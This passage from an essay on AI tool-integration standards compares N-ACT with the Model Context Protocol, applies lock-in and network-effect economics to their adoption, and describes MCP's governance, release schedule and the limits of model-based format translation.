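N-ACT is meant for companies where a person selects the tools and writes instructions for them before any customer arrives. It keeps the model's task small by limiting each argument to a string, a whole number, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a list. It could handle the bookshop's `create_order`, but not a tool that takes a list of ISBNs.

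Its most useful idea is how it handles versions. Once a service has published a tool, it may not change the tool's description or arguments under the same version number. A later version may add only optional arguments and further outputs, and clients can keep calling an earlier one. These rules would have prevented the silent changes found in the census on servers that obeyed them.

One of Rosenberg and White's main reasons for a separate protocol was that N-ACT's requests are independent, whereas MCP used sessions. MCP has since dropped sessions, so that reason no longer applies.

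### Why a better design may lose

Economists explained in the 1980s why an established standard can beat a better one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of adopter who arrive in random order. Each kind prefers a different technology, but both also gain from having many fellow users. An adopter who prefers B gets

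- *a* + *r* × (number of A users) from choosing A
- *b* + *r* × (number of B users) from choosing B

A developer who prefers B's design will still choose A once A's lead in users exceeds (*b* − *a*) ÷ *r*, where *a* and *b* are the values the developer places on the two designs and *r* is the gain from each additional user. If *a* is 4, *b* is 10 and *r* is 0.5, the lead has to exceed 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 users. After that, everyone chooses A and B never catches up. Which technology gets ahead first depends on chance.

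N-ACT appeared 11 months after MCP, when a new plugin could reach many clients through MCP but none through N-ACT. A call centre might have preferred N-ACT's design and still chosen MCP. We can't tell from the model whether this is why the N-ACT draft lapsed, since many drafts lapse.

Lock-in to MCP has not meant lock-in to its first design. The maintainers replaced the core of the protocol and kept its users, which nobody could do for the typewriter keyboard. Paul David used the keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), where he argued that competition had pushed the industry into standardising too early and on the wrong system. (Liebowitz and Margolis later disputed the evidence that a better keyboard had lost.)

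Sessions look like a case of standardising too early. MCP included them before anyone knew how clients would use them, clients then used them in incompatible ways, and removing them broke the protocol. Agent Plugins risked standardising too late. It was written after skills and MCP servers already worked in many clients, and it leaves out commands and hooks because these still differ between clients. The wait meant that developers such as Context7's had to maintain four packages in the meantime.

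Adoption of the July version fits another model from the period. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that firms may all stay with an old standard even though they would all be better off with a new one, because none is sure the others will follow. MCP's libraries support both versions, which removes the danger of switching first but also most of the penalty for never switching.

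Large companies' support for these standards is harder to explain. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility because it gives smaller rivals the same benefits. OpenAI had the best-known client and its own plugin system, yet adopted a competitor's protocol. It may see plugins as a way to make ChatGPT more valuable rather than as the product it competes on. The Next Web suggests, less generously, that a shared format may mainly strengthen the few clients that already have the users.

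### Who can change MCP

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now holds MCP, so no single company owns the protocol. The foundation doesn't write the specification. Anyone may bring an idea to one of the project's working groups, but a group of Core Maintainers, including Nick Cooper of OpenAI, decides which proposals to accept. The Lead Maintainers, including MCP's co-creator Soria Parra, can veto a decision.

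This arrangement gives competitors a real but unequal say, and it leaves out most of the people a change affects. The bookshop's developer, for example, has no vote and can object to a new version only by continuing to run the old one.

From 2027, MCP's maintainers plan to release a new version every March and September. Under the schedule in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026), planning begins eight months before each release. The maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before release, and test versions of the main libraries follow a month later. In the last month, only critical fixes approved by a vote of the Core Maintainers can go in. A proposal that misses the deadline waits for the next release.

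The schedule of two versions a year makes changes easier to prepare for, but it doesn't make them rarer. MCP had five versions in its first 20 months, about one every five months after the first, which is nearly the same pace.

### What a model can translate

In the announcement of the Model Context Protocol's final candidate, a server asks the user a question with a result marked `inputRequired`. The final specification spells it `input_required`. A person or a model would treat these as the same, but a conventional program looking for one won't recognise the other. Models help most with differences like this.

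Models can also write adapters before any user needs them. When Willison redesigned his library, he had Claude Code read the Python libraries of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral and write commands that captured each vendor's raw responses. This work used to take a programmer days of reading. Once written, the adapter is ordinary software, so it needs no extra model runs and behaves the same way every time.

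A model can't help with the failed handshakes in the table above during a user's request. The client and server have to agree on a version before the client can fetch any tools, so if they don't agree, the model receives nothing to interpret. A coding model could update the server beforehand, but the server's owner would have to ask for the update and install it.

Apache Magpie is a good test of translation at run time because it needs several clients to prompt the user to finish an upgrade when the package changes. In Claude Code, a hook runs a script at the start of every session to compare the version numbers. Gemini CLI has no such hook, so Magpie includes written instructions for the model to make the comparison itself. Magpie's documentation calls the script deterministic and the instructions advisory. The model can make the comparison, but nothing guarantees that it will. This hardly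 matters for a reminder, but written instructions would be a poor replacement for a hook that blocked payments above 500 euros.

Other translations fail because the information is missing. No model can tell from an unchanged schema that a shop has begun to count `copies` in boxes of ten. *Same Name, Different Server* proposes that registries keep versions of tool definitions and show clients what has changed. A model could then read the change and judge whether it matters, provided the developer had described it.

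Easy translation also weakens the case for agreeing on a format. In Arthur's model, it lowers *r*, since a developer gains less from using the same format as everyone else. If *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example above, A needs a lead of more than 60 users instead of 12 before B's supporters give up. Both better designs and duplicates would then survive longer. Farrell and Saloner found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992) that converters can leave people worse off overall, because someone who chooses the less common technology and relies on a converter doesn't bear the loss to everybody else from a smaller common network. Context7's makers could have a coding model keep all four of their old packages up to date, which would be convenient for them but would leave the next client's developers free to invent a fifth format.
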